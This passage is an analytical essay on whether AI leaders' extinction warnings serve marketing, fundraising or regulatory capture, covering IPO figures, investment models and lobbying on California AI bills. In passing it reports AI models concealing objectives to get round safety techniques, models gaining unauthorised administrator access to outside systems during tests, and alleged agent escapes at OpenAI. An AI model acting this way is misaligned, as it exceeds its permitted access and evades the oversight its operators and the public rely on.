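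Anthropic and OpenAI are much larger now, yet in 2026 their leaders' warnings have grown louder. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that, before Amodei's September essay appeared, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had already described AI as speeding into a frightening, uncontrollable phase. The last endorsement by a rival came nine hours after the essay was published, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 23 September, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate before the technology outpaced humanity's ability to control it, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026).

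Lovely's observation was accurate up to 2024, but it isn't a rule about large companies. Altman's change of tone is especially hard to reconcile with such a rule. As his company kept growing, he went from expecting the best world ever to acknowledging that AI could escape human control.

The return of the warnings does not show that there was a marketing plan either, because their timing has other possible explanations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which fits the charge. But the warnings also followed the July break-ins, which would have alarmed a sincere executive. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, in an interview that *Fortune* released on the same day as Amodei's essay. Someone using fear to sell shares would have been more likely to go ahead with the sale, although ABC News described the stock market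 as jittery, which would have been another reason to wait.

### Business buyers, consumers and recruits

Whether warnings help to sell AI depends on who hears them. In March 2026 Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argued that a bad pitch to consumers could be a good one to investors and big business customers. Merchant's argument is strongest for business buyers. A manager who thinks AI is about to transform an industry may buy it out of fear of the competition, and may not care whether the public likes it. But the same manager needs software that follows instructions, and reports of models breaking into other companies' systems offer no reassurance about that.

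Merchant expected fear to make consumers curious. That was more plausible in 2023, when chatbots were new, than it is now that AI is familiar and unpopular. Companies' paid advertising also takes a different approach. Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If fear attracted ordinary users, one would expect some advertisements to use it.

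Several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they had the opposite worry, that anti-AI sentiment might grow strong enough to support a "ban AI" movement heading into 2028. They said they felt lost and divided about how to offer a more uplifting message. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, complained that they were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". The statements that prompted the article were mostly about lost jobs and social disruption, so the executives were not worrying about extinction warnings alone. Axios did not name the worried executives, so readers cannot tell whether they were the ones giving the warnings or their rivals.

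They had reason to be afraid. By September, Berkowitz reported, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. No company would choose an advertisement that might get its product banned. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), where he writes that such plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". This is a good objection to the idea of a clever plan, though executives do sometimes run foolish campaigns. It has less force against Serazio, whose argument doesn't require anyone to have planned anything.

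Merchant and Axios both argue from incentives and give no measurements of how warnings affect sales, though such measurements could be better evidence than arguments about motive. Jacobin observes that the warnings haven't hurt business, but the products improved greatly over the same years, so sales might have grown even faster without the warnings. A proper test would show the same product to similar groups of customers, one with the warning and one without, and compare how many bought it.

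Even if each audience reacted as Axios expects, a warning could either raise or lower a company's total sales. Suppose a company earns $7 billion a year from businesses and $3 billion from consumers. If a warning raises business sales by 2 per cent and lowers consumer sales by 5 per cent, the company gains $140 million and loses $150 million, so its total sales fall by $10 million. If consumer sales fall by only 4 per cent, its total sales rise by $20 million.

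Recruits are a smaller audience, but AI companies compete hard for them. Talk of extinction may attract an engineer who wants to work on the most important technology in the world, and a safety researcher may prefer an employer who admits the danger. Lovely thinks AI companies no longer need such fears to attract engineers, if they ever did.

The same message can also drive people away. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, described his choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an institution ("exit") and trying to change it from within ("voice"). Hubinger, who publicly supported Coxon's warning, stayed at Anthropic.

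## Why investors fund companies that warn of extinction

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, less than a month after telling prospective buyers in writing that AI might threaten humanity's existence. It raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This was the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June.

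### Warnings and money in 2026

In his January essay, quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), Amodei wrote that people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Four months later, private investors valued his company, Anthropic, at $965 billion. At the IPO price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others can still acquire, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

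Demand was stronger than Anthropic had planned for. Two days before the listing, it was still proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of the range (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold about 980 million. The shares closed at just over $97, after an opening jump that briefly valued the company above $2 trillion (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

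OpenAI found it harder to raise money that autumn. Days after its leaders' warnings in September, investors were offering to value it at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*). By December it had cut the sum it wanted from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

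The large technology companies are spending on a similar scale. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

| Date | Warnings | Funding and listings |
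|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Three rival chief executives sign the extinction statement | – |
| January 2026 | Amodei's first essay | – |
| May–June 2026 | – | Anthropic valued at $965 billion; submits a confidential draft of its listing documents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, Jacob Coxon and Amodei's second essay | OpenAI seeks $30 billion |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's public filing mentions existential risk | – |
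| November 2026 | – | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion |
| December 2026 | – | OpenAI reduces its target to $20 billion |

Some critics think the warnings help bring in money. VandeHei and Allen mention the accusation that OpenAI and Anthropic hype their products to raise their valuations. But warnings are now so frequent that almost any large funding round will fall within a few months of one, and advances in the models could easily lead to both, since more capable models earn more and also frighten the people who build them.

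Anthropic's sales alone could explain most of the investors' enthusiasm. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. A company growing that fast would attract investors even if its chief executive had never mentioned extinction.

Funding also doesn't track the warnings closely. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar warnings within days of each other, but Anthropic then raised more than it had planned while OpenAI had to lower its goals. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, whose leaders have mostly avoided or rejected talk of extinction, account for about $535 billion of the planned capital spending. This doesn't prove that the warnings have no effect, because OpenAI might have struggled even more without them.

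Anthropic's pitch to investors, which mentioned danger but mainly promised benefits, is more direct evidence. In the video for prospective investors, Amodei said that if Anthropic got things right, "we can create an age of miracles", and that the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully. If Anthropic had thought fear was what sold its shares, it would probably have put the danger first. The founders did link danger to power in their letter to shareholders, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

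### Why a risk of extinction need not deter an investor

Extinction would make all investments worthless, so the risk that an AI company might kill everyone gives investors no financial reason to put their money elsewhere.

Suppose that if humanity survives, each dollar in an AI share grows to $1.85 on average over some period, and each dollar in an index fund, which holds a little of every large company, grows to $1.15. Now add a 10 per cent chance of extinction, after which both are worth nothing. The average returns become

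AI share: 0.9 × 1.85 = 1.665

Index fund: 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035

The AI share returns 1.61 times as much as the index fund, as it did without the risk. The ratio is the same whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, because the chance of survival multiplies both returns and cancels out. The risk of extinction doesn't change a risk-averse investor's choice either, since death is equally bad whatever they own. An investor could therefore believe the executives completely and still buy the shares.

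The risk does give people a reason to save less. At a 20 per cent chance of extinction, the index fund would return on average $0.92 for each dollar invested, and the AI share would return $1.48. The AI share would still look like the better investment for whatever people did save.

The cancellation is exact only if extinction is equally likely whether AI disappoints or succeeds, and it is probably more likely if AI succeeds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. According to VandeHei and Allen, the prospect of AI building better AI also frightens people inside the companies, because a system that improves itself could become much harder to predict or control.

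Suppose AI is equally likely to disappoint or to succeed. If it disappoints, the AI share returns 0.5 and the index fund 1.05. If it succeeds, they return 3.2 and 1.25. The averages are again 1.85 and 1.15. If the whole 10 per cent risk of extinction falls in the futures where AI succeeds, it removes some of the AI share's best results and so reduces its advantage over the index fund.

An accident that people survived would also hurt the AI share more than the index fund, because courts could bankrupt the company responsible and governments could ban its product while most other companies carried on. The last row of the table is based on a 10 per cent chance of an accident that makes the AI share worthless and leaves the index fund with a return of 0.9.

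| Illustrative case | AI share | Index fund | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 1.85 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| 10% chance of extinction, whatever happens to AI | 1.665 | 1.035 | 1.61 |
| 10% chance of extinction, only if AI succeeds | 1.53 | 1.025 | 1.49 |
| 10% chance of an accident that people survive | 1.665 | 1.125 | 1.48 |

A purely financial investor therefore has at least as much reason to worry about a bad accident as about the end of the world. But the AI share is far ahead of the index fund in every row. Only a much larger risk, or a much smaller expected profit, would make the index fund the better choice.

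### When the investment raises the risk

The example treats the chance of extinction as fixed, like the chance of an asteroid strike. But if money speeds up the development of dangerous AI, the investor's decision slightly changes the risk for everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that every trillion dollars invested in AI raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Nobody knows the real figure. An investor who puts $10,000 into an AI share instead of the index fund gains $6,300 on average, using the returns above. That $10,000 is one hundred-millionth of a trillion dollars, so it raises the chance of extinction by one in ten billion. If the investor values his or her own life at $10 million, the expected loss from that added risk is a tenth of a cent.

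There are about eight billion people, however, so an additional one-in-ten-billion chance that all of them die adds 0.8 deaths on average. If their lives are worth the same $10 million each, the investment costs humanity $8 million. The investor keeps the $6,300 and bears almost none of that cost. Economists call this an externality, with pollution as the usual example.

The effect of one person's money could be far smaller than this. Other investors might supply the money anyway, and someone who buys an existing share on the stock exchange pays its previous owner, not the company. Funding a careful developer might even lower the risk if careless ones would otherwise lead. But if the warnings are true and investment does speed up the danger, investors' willingness to pay is not evidence that society should welcome the investment.

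Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied what a society that counted everyone's lives would choose. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) he imagines that people can run AI for as long as they like and then stop. While it runs, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, and each year brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

g > δv, which means v < g/δ = 10,

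where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

The result depends heavily on how quickly v rises. If doubling consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, v rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 10 after 40 years. By then people consume about 55 times as much as at the start, but they have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, v reaches 10 after four and a half years, and people stop after running a total risk of about 4 per cent. Jones also found that people should accept much larger risks if AI would cure diseases as well as make them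 richer, because they would then be weighing the lives it could save against the lives it could end.

The growth rate and the yearly risk are assumptions, so the model can't show how much AI the world should build, but it does show that two people who agree on the danger can reasonably disagree about whether to keep developing AI. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimated that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the risk would be justified in most of the cases he considered. An ordinary investor has no reason to pay for that, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

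### What market prices can reveal

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors believe the warnings, since a believer and a sceptic might pay the same amount for an AI share. Interest rates should be more informative. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish started from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + δ + γg

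Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is again the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to die soon or to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so they would need higher interest to put money aside. Long-term rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause either extinction or rapid growth.

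The three economists thought long-term real rates in early 2023 were too low to fit either belief, and concluded that investors as a whole did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. Investors could have been wrong, and the economists argued that anyone who thought so could profit by borrowing at those rates, though someone who expected extinction would gain only by spending the money before it happened.

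Expectations of very fast growth show up more clearly in interest rates than a moderate fear of extinction does. With impatience of 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent and γ equal to 1, the formula gives a rate of 3 per cent. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 1 per cent a year, and would raise the rate only to 4 per cent. Government borrowing or a central bank could easily produce a change of that size. Expected growth of 10 per cent, with no risk of extinction, would raise the rate to 11 per cent.

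In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi reported that long-term interest rates fell around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Rates would have risen if each new model had made investors more afraid of extinction or more confident of explosive growth.

No published study appears to have measured how share prices react when an executive warns of extinction. A researcher would compare the share's movement after each of many warnings with the movement expected from the rest of the market. This was impossible for Anthropic before November, because its shares did not trade publicly, and it is still impossible for OpenAI for the same reason. Nvidia's shares do trade, but if they fell after a call to slow AI development, the reason might simply be that investors expected the company to sell fewer chips.

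Anthropic's first day of trading doesn't settle the matter. According to Stan, the main US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because of worries about the outlook for AI, even as Anthropic's shares rose. An analyst quoted in the article thought the listing would help reassure the market about AI's potential, which suggests that investors were worried more about profits than survival.

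### What Anthropic told its investors

Executives who exaggerate in a blog post may be embarrassed but are seldom sued. The rules are stricter for an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares in the United States. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement misstated a material fact or left out one they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Its directors and bankers may also have to pay unless they can show they checked the statement with reasonable care.

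Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. In the risk section, the company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic says this may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

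Investors also learned that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. This makes the externality worse, because shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, and victims would bear any damage that the company and its insurers couldn't pay for.

Some of the disclosures describe events that have already happened. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, altered the system's settings and opened personal information about one individual. According to Anthropic, there was no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

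Anthropic's section on risks takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But most of those 93 pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computers, and length is a bad measure of danger. In Mills's comparison, the quantum-computing company Quantinuum ranks second, with about 50,000 words of risks to Anthropic's 70,000, though nobody expects it to cause human extinction.

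Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot". He noticed that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a great mission. If he is right, the company was more reassuring to investors than Amodei had been to the public. That would count against the idea that it uses fear to raise money.

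Anthropic had to update the document as things changed. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. On 10 November it added that it had met that definition, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

### How much the law adds to a warning

The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that talking about existential risk used to have few downsides for Anthropic and even helped its brand, whereas the company can be held legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That makes some parts of the filing more credible than a speech. For example, lawyers could check in court whether the four models broke into other systems and whether people inside Anthropic are worried about extinction, so an investor can be fairly confident that both are true.

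The law gives much less reason to think that the company's leaders expect a catastrophe. It punishes companies for leaving out or understating a risk far more often than for overstating one. Courts are also reluctant to let shareholders sue over a danger that the company clearly described to them, so a long list of risks helps protect the company from such suits. Amodei had already put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. After that, any careful lawyer would have told Anthropic to mention the danger, whether or not its leaders still believed in it. In terms of Spence's model, sincere and insincere companies would both include the warning, so it reveals little about which kind Anthropic is.

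An opinion about the future is also harder to punish in court than a false statement of fact. In a 2015 case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion does not violate the Securities Act of 1933 merely because it turns out to be wrong. Anyone suing over an insincere opinion would have to show that the speaker did not believe it.

But companies can't protect themselves with vague warnings about things that have already gone wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for describing security problems as a mere possibility after discovering one. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to report its break-ins accurately. Investors have no similar assurance about the chance of extinction, even from the SEC, which does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus.

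### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A warning that protects a company from lawsuits by its shareholders may help other people sue it. If a company publicly predicts a kind of harm and then causes it, the victims can argue that the harm was foreseeable and that the company should have prevented it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of endangering the public and making deceptive claims about safety. The state wants financial penalties and a court order to stop the danger.

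California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", mainly because of what OpenAI knew and did. Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, removed protections that its public models have, and missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court has not yet ruled on these claims.

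The OpenAI warnings that Bonta cites are about the use of AI for cyberattacks, not extinction. He points out that the company gave these warnings for almost ten years while assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards. He uses the warnings to help show that OpenAI understood the danger, and he bases his accusation of deception on the assurances. OpenAI might have been in less trouble if it had given the same warnings without the assurances.

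Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He uses their statement to argue that strong controls are urgent, not to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack. He thinks OpenAI's "self-serving statements" encouraged fantasies about rogue AI, when the simple explanation for the attack was that the company had been careless.

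This legal danger does not make a warning more believable, even though the company is handing evidence to its opponents. An executive who privately thinks the threat of extinction is imaginary expects no disaster, and therefore no lawsuit about one, so he sees little risk in giving the warning. An executive who thinks the disaster may really happen has more to fear from having predicted it.

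## The charge that warnings seek favourable regulation or distract from present harms

Critics also accuse AI companies of using warnings of extinction to influence the law. Some say the companies want to frighten lawmakers into passing strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Others say the warnings help companies avoid regulation by distracting lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Both accusations could be true of a company that wants strict rules for the most advanced models and weak ones for everyday products, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

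### How strict rules can help large companies

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that should restrain them to serve their own interests. The economist Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why moral campaigns make this easier. He had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government and expected to have to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, people in the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would get rid of the rules.

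Yandle compared these people to bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because those laws shut down their competitors for the day. Baptists lobbied for the same laws because they disapproved of drinking, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Yandle thought industries were most successful at winning favourable laws when the public was already worried about a real problem, as it was about alcohol.

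The Baptists in his story are sincere. An AI executive could be both a Baptist, who fears the technology, and a bootlegger, who profits from the rules. Regulatory capture can therefore happen even if every warning is honest.

Rules help large companies most when every company pays about the same amount to comply, whatever its size. Suppose safety testing costs any AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, and 40 per cent for a start-up that sells $50 million. If ten such start-ups close and the large company picks up a tenth of their combined sales, it sells $50 million more. If half of that is profit, it gains $25 million, which is $5 million more than it spends on testing. If the testing cost every developer 1 per cent of its sales instead, the large company would have no such advantage.

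Rules could also protect companies from competitors that give their models away. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so anyone can download and change it. If a law made developers responsible for every later use of their models, a company that runs its model on its own computers could comply, but a developer whose model is already on thousands of other people's machines would find the law very hard to obey.

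### The accusers and what they stand to gain

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competition from open-source AI (TechNewsWorld, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). He especially opposed licensing, which he thought would "crush innovation", though he told the newspaper that he supported "thoughtful regulation" (SiliconANGLE (2023)). Ng had some reason to be suspicious. That May, Altman had asked Congress to create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most powerful AI systems. In the same month, someone leaked a memo, supposedly by a Google researcher, warning that open-source AI was "quietly eating our lunch".

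Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported.

Two years later, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge against a single company, Anthropic. Its co-founder Jack Clark had published an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks's reply that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory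 capture"*.

The accusers had interests of their own. Ng runs a fund that creates and invests in AI start-ups. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* noted that LeCun's employer relied on open models such as Llama. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a government official (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). All three could have lost money or influence under strict rules, so their word alone is no better than the executives', and the companies' lobbying is better evidence than either.

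### What the companies lobbied for

If companies warn of extinction to get strict rules, they should support strict rules when lawmakers propose them. The table lists their positions on the main proposals. A position fits capture if it would make the rules favour the company, and fits concern if someone who feared a catastrophe would probably take it. Most of the entries up to 2025 come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but most of these positions are also publicly recorded elsewhere.

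| Company | Measure | Position | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | EU AI Act (2022–23) | Lobbied to keep its general models out of the "high-risk" class | Capture, through weaker rules |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Neither |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 | Cautiously supported after amendments | Both |
| xAI | SB 1047 | Musk supported | Concern |
| Anthropic | California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Both |
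| Google | SB 53 | Its trade group opposed | Neither |
| OpenAI, Meta | SB 53 | Accounts differ: opposed, or no public stance | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Opposed | Both |
| OpenAI, Meta | Federal law overriding state AI laws (2025) | Supported | Capture, if the federal law were weaker |
| OpenAI executive and investors | Leading the Future, a political fund (2025–26) | Financed | Neither |
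| Anthropic | Public First, a rival fund (2026) | Financed | Both |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with power to block releases (2026) | Proposed | Both |
| Google DeepMind | Testing by an industry-funded body (2026) | Proposed | Both |
| OpenAI | International body to certify companies (2026) | Proposed | Both |
| Anthropic | MATCH and OVERWATCH, federal bills on chip exports (2026) | Supported | Both |

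OpenAI's European lobbying is the clearest case of a company asking for regulation in public and resisting it in private. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on company documents obtained through freedom of information requests. In September 2022 OpenAI told officials that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". A high-risk label would have brought strict duties of transparency and human oversight. In spring 2023 Altman toured world capitals calling for global regulation. That June the European Parliament approved a text that no longer treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter rules, so the change can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

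OpenAI helped shape the rules in its own favour, which is capture in a broad sense. But this differs from what Ng described, because OpenAI was seeking lighter duties for itself and told officials that its product was fairly safe, a case that would have been weaker if it had frightened them.

SB 1047 was a better test of Ng's theory. The bill would have required safety testing for many models that cost more than $100 million to develop, protection for whistleblowers, and a way to shut down a runaway model. If the largest companies wanted rules that burdened their competitors, they should have liked at least some of this, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The Markup (2024) reported that opponents warned of compliance costs that could cripple start-ups, although very few start-ups could spend $100 million on a model.

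In a letter on 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle dangers to national security and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Anthropic's Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom the same day that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Anthropic had helped to write the amendments. Musk called it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill, citing the "risk to the public" (Fortune (2024)). His company, xAI, was only a year old and would have had to comply, so it is hard to explain his support as an attempt at regulatory capture. Newsom vetoed the bill.

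Opposing a safety bill doesn't prove that a company is unconcerned about safety, because the bill may be badly written. Amodei himself had doubts about SB 1047. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out how quickly Altman moved, in fifteen months, from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a safety measure.

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures. An analysis for the California State Assembly called its approach "very light-touch". The office of its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said it turned the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing it, and might have gained if the law forced less careful rivals to do the same work. The endorsement is also consistent with concern about catastrophe, since a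 company with that concern would want its rivals to do that work too.

The Future of Life Institute records no public stance on SB 53 by OpenAI or Meta, but GovTech describes them as among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents". OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to bring California's rules into line with federal and international ones. The two sources may define opposition differently, since the institute lists that letter under the separate question of whether federal law should override state law. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

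### Money in the 2026 elections

The disagreement then moved to elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reported that the funds, described as backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, aimed to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who pushed them. The money linked to OpenAI came from an executive and investors rather than the company itself. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First, a rival network that supports regulation.

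The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises figures from Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 per cent, supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written New York's AI safety bill. Bores lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost in November.

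People close to OpenAI would be unlikely to spend money opposing state rules if they thought fear had brought them the rules they wanted. They might still want a single federal law that suited them better, but that is different from wanting strict regulation. Anthropic's spending fits the capture theory better, though a worried company would also fund candidates who share its worry.

### The proposals of 2026

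In 2026 the leaders of all three companies asked for regulation. Amodei's proposal was the strictest. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that Anthropic had previously supported laws that required only openness, because nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. He now wanted outside experts to test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

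Axios compared Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve aircraft designs. Hassabis proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could become compulsory. Altman wanted an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. Axios noted that the three men's companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated approval process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

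These proposals could therefore lead to regulatory capture, whatever the intent behind them. Hassabis's plan adds another risk, because a body that depends on the industry's money may be reluctant to offend it. Amodei's plan gives the government more power over his own company, Anthropic. This could be expensive for Anthropic, since the Trump administration had already intervened over its Fable and Mythos models that summer. But a company that faces improvised restrictions also has a business reason to prefer a settled procedure.

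Other companies want different rules. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised a letter in July supporting open-weight models, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for giving many people access to powerful AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help Chinese companies build open-weight models, but he did not call for a ban on the models themselves. Each executive's view of safety closely matches what his company sells. For example, Nvidia sells the chips that run everyone's models, while Anthropic has to compete with free ones.

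Amodei also called two pending federal bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". Both concern exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Such controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but someone who feared that a dictatorship might get powerful AI first would also want them. The harder test of Anthropic's sincerity will come when Congress votes on mandatory testing, because a company can easily support the idea in an essay and then lobby against the thresholds and penalties in a bill.

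### Whether exemptions answer the charge

Amodei replied to Sacks within a week. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he pointed out that SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He had told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it.

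This is a good reply in the case of SB 53. A company that wanted to crush small rivals would not ask lawmakers to exempt them. Publishing safety procedures is also cheap for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, so the law does little to hinder even the rivals it covers.

This reply is weaker when the rules are stricter. If compliance costs $20 million, as in the earlier example, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue pays 4 per cent of it, while the company with $10 billion pays 0.2 per cent. The exemption protects start-ups while they are too small to threaten the leaders and ends as they become serious competitors. A threshold based on computing power, such as the one Amodei proposed in 2026, could also apply to a new company that has raised enough money to train a large model but has hardly any customers.

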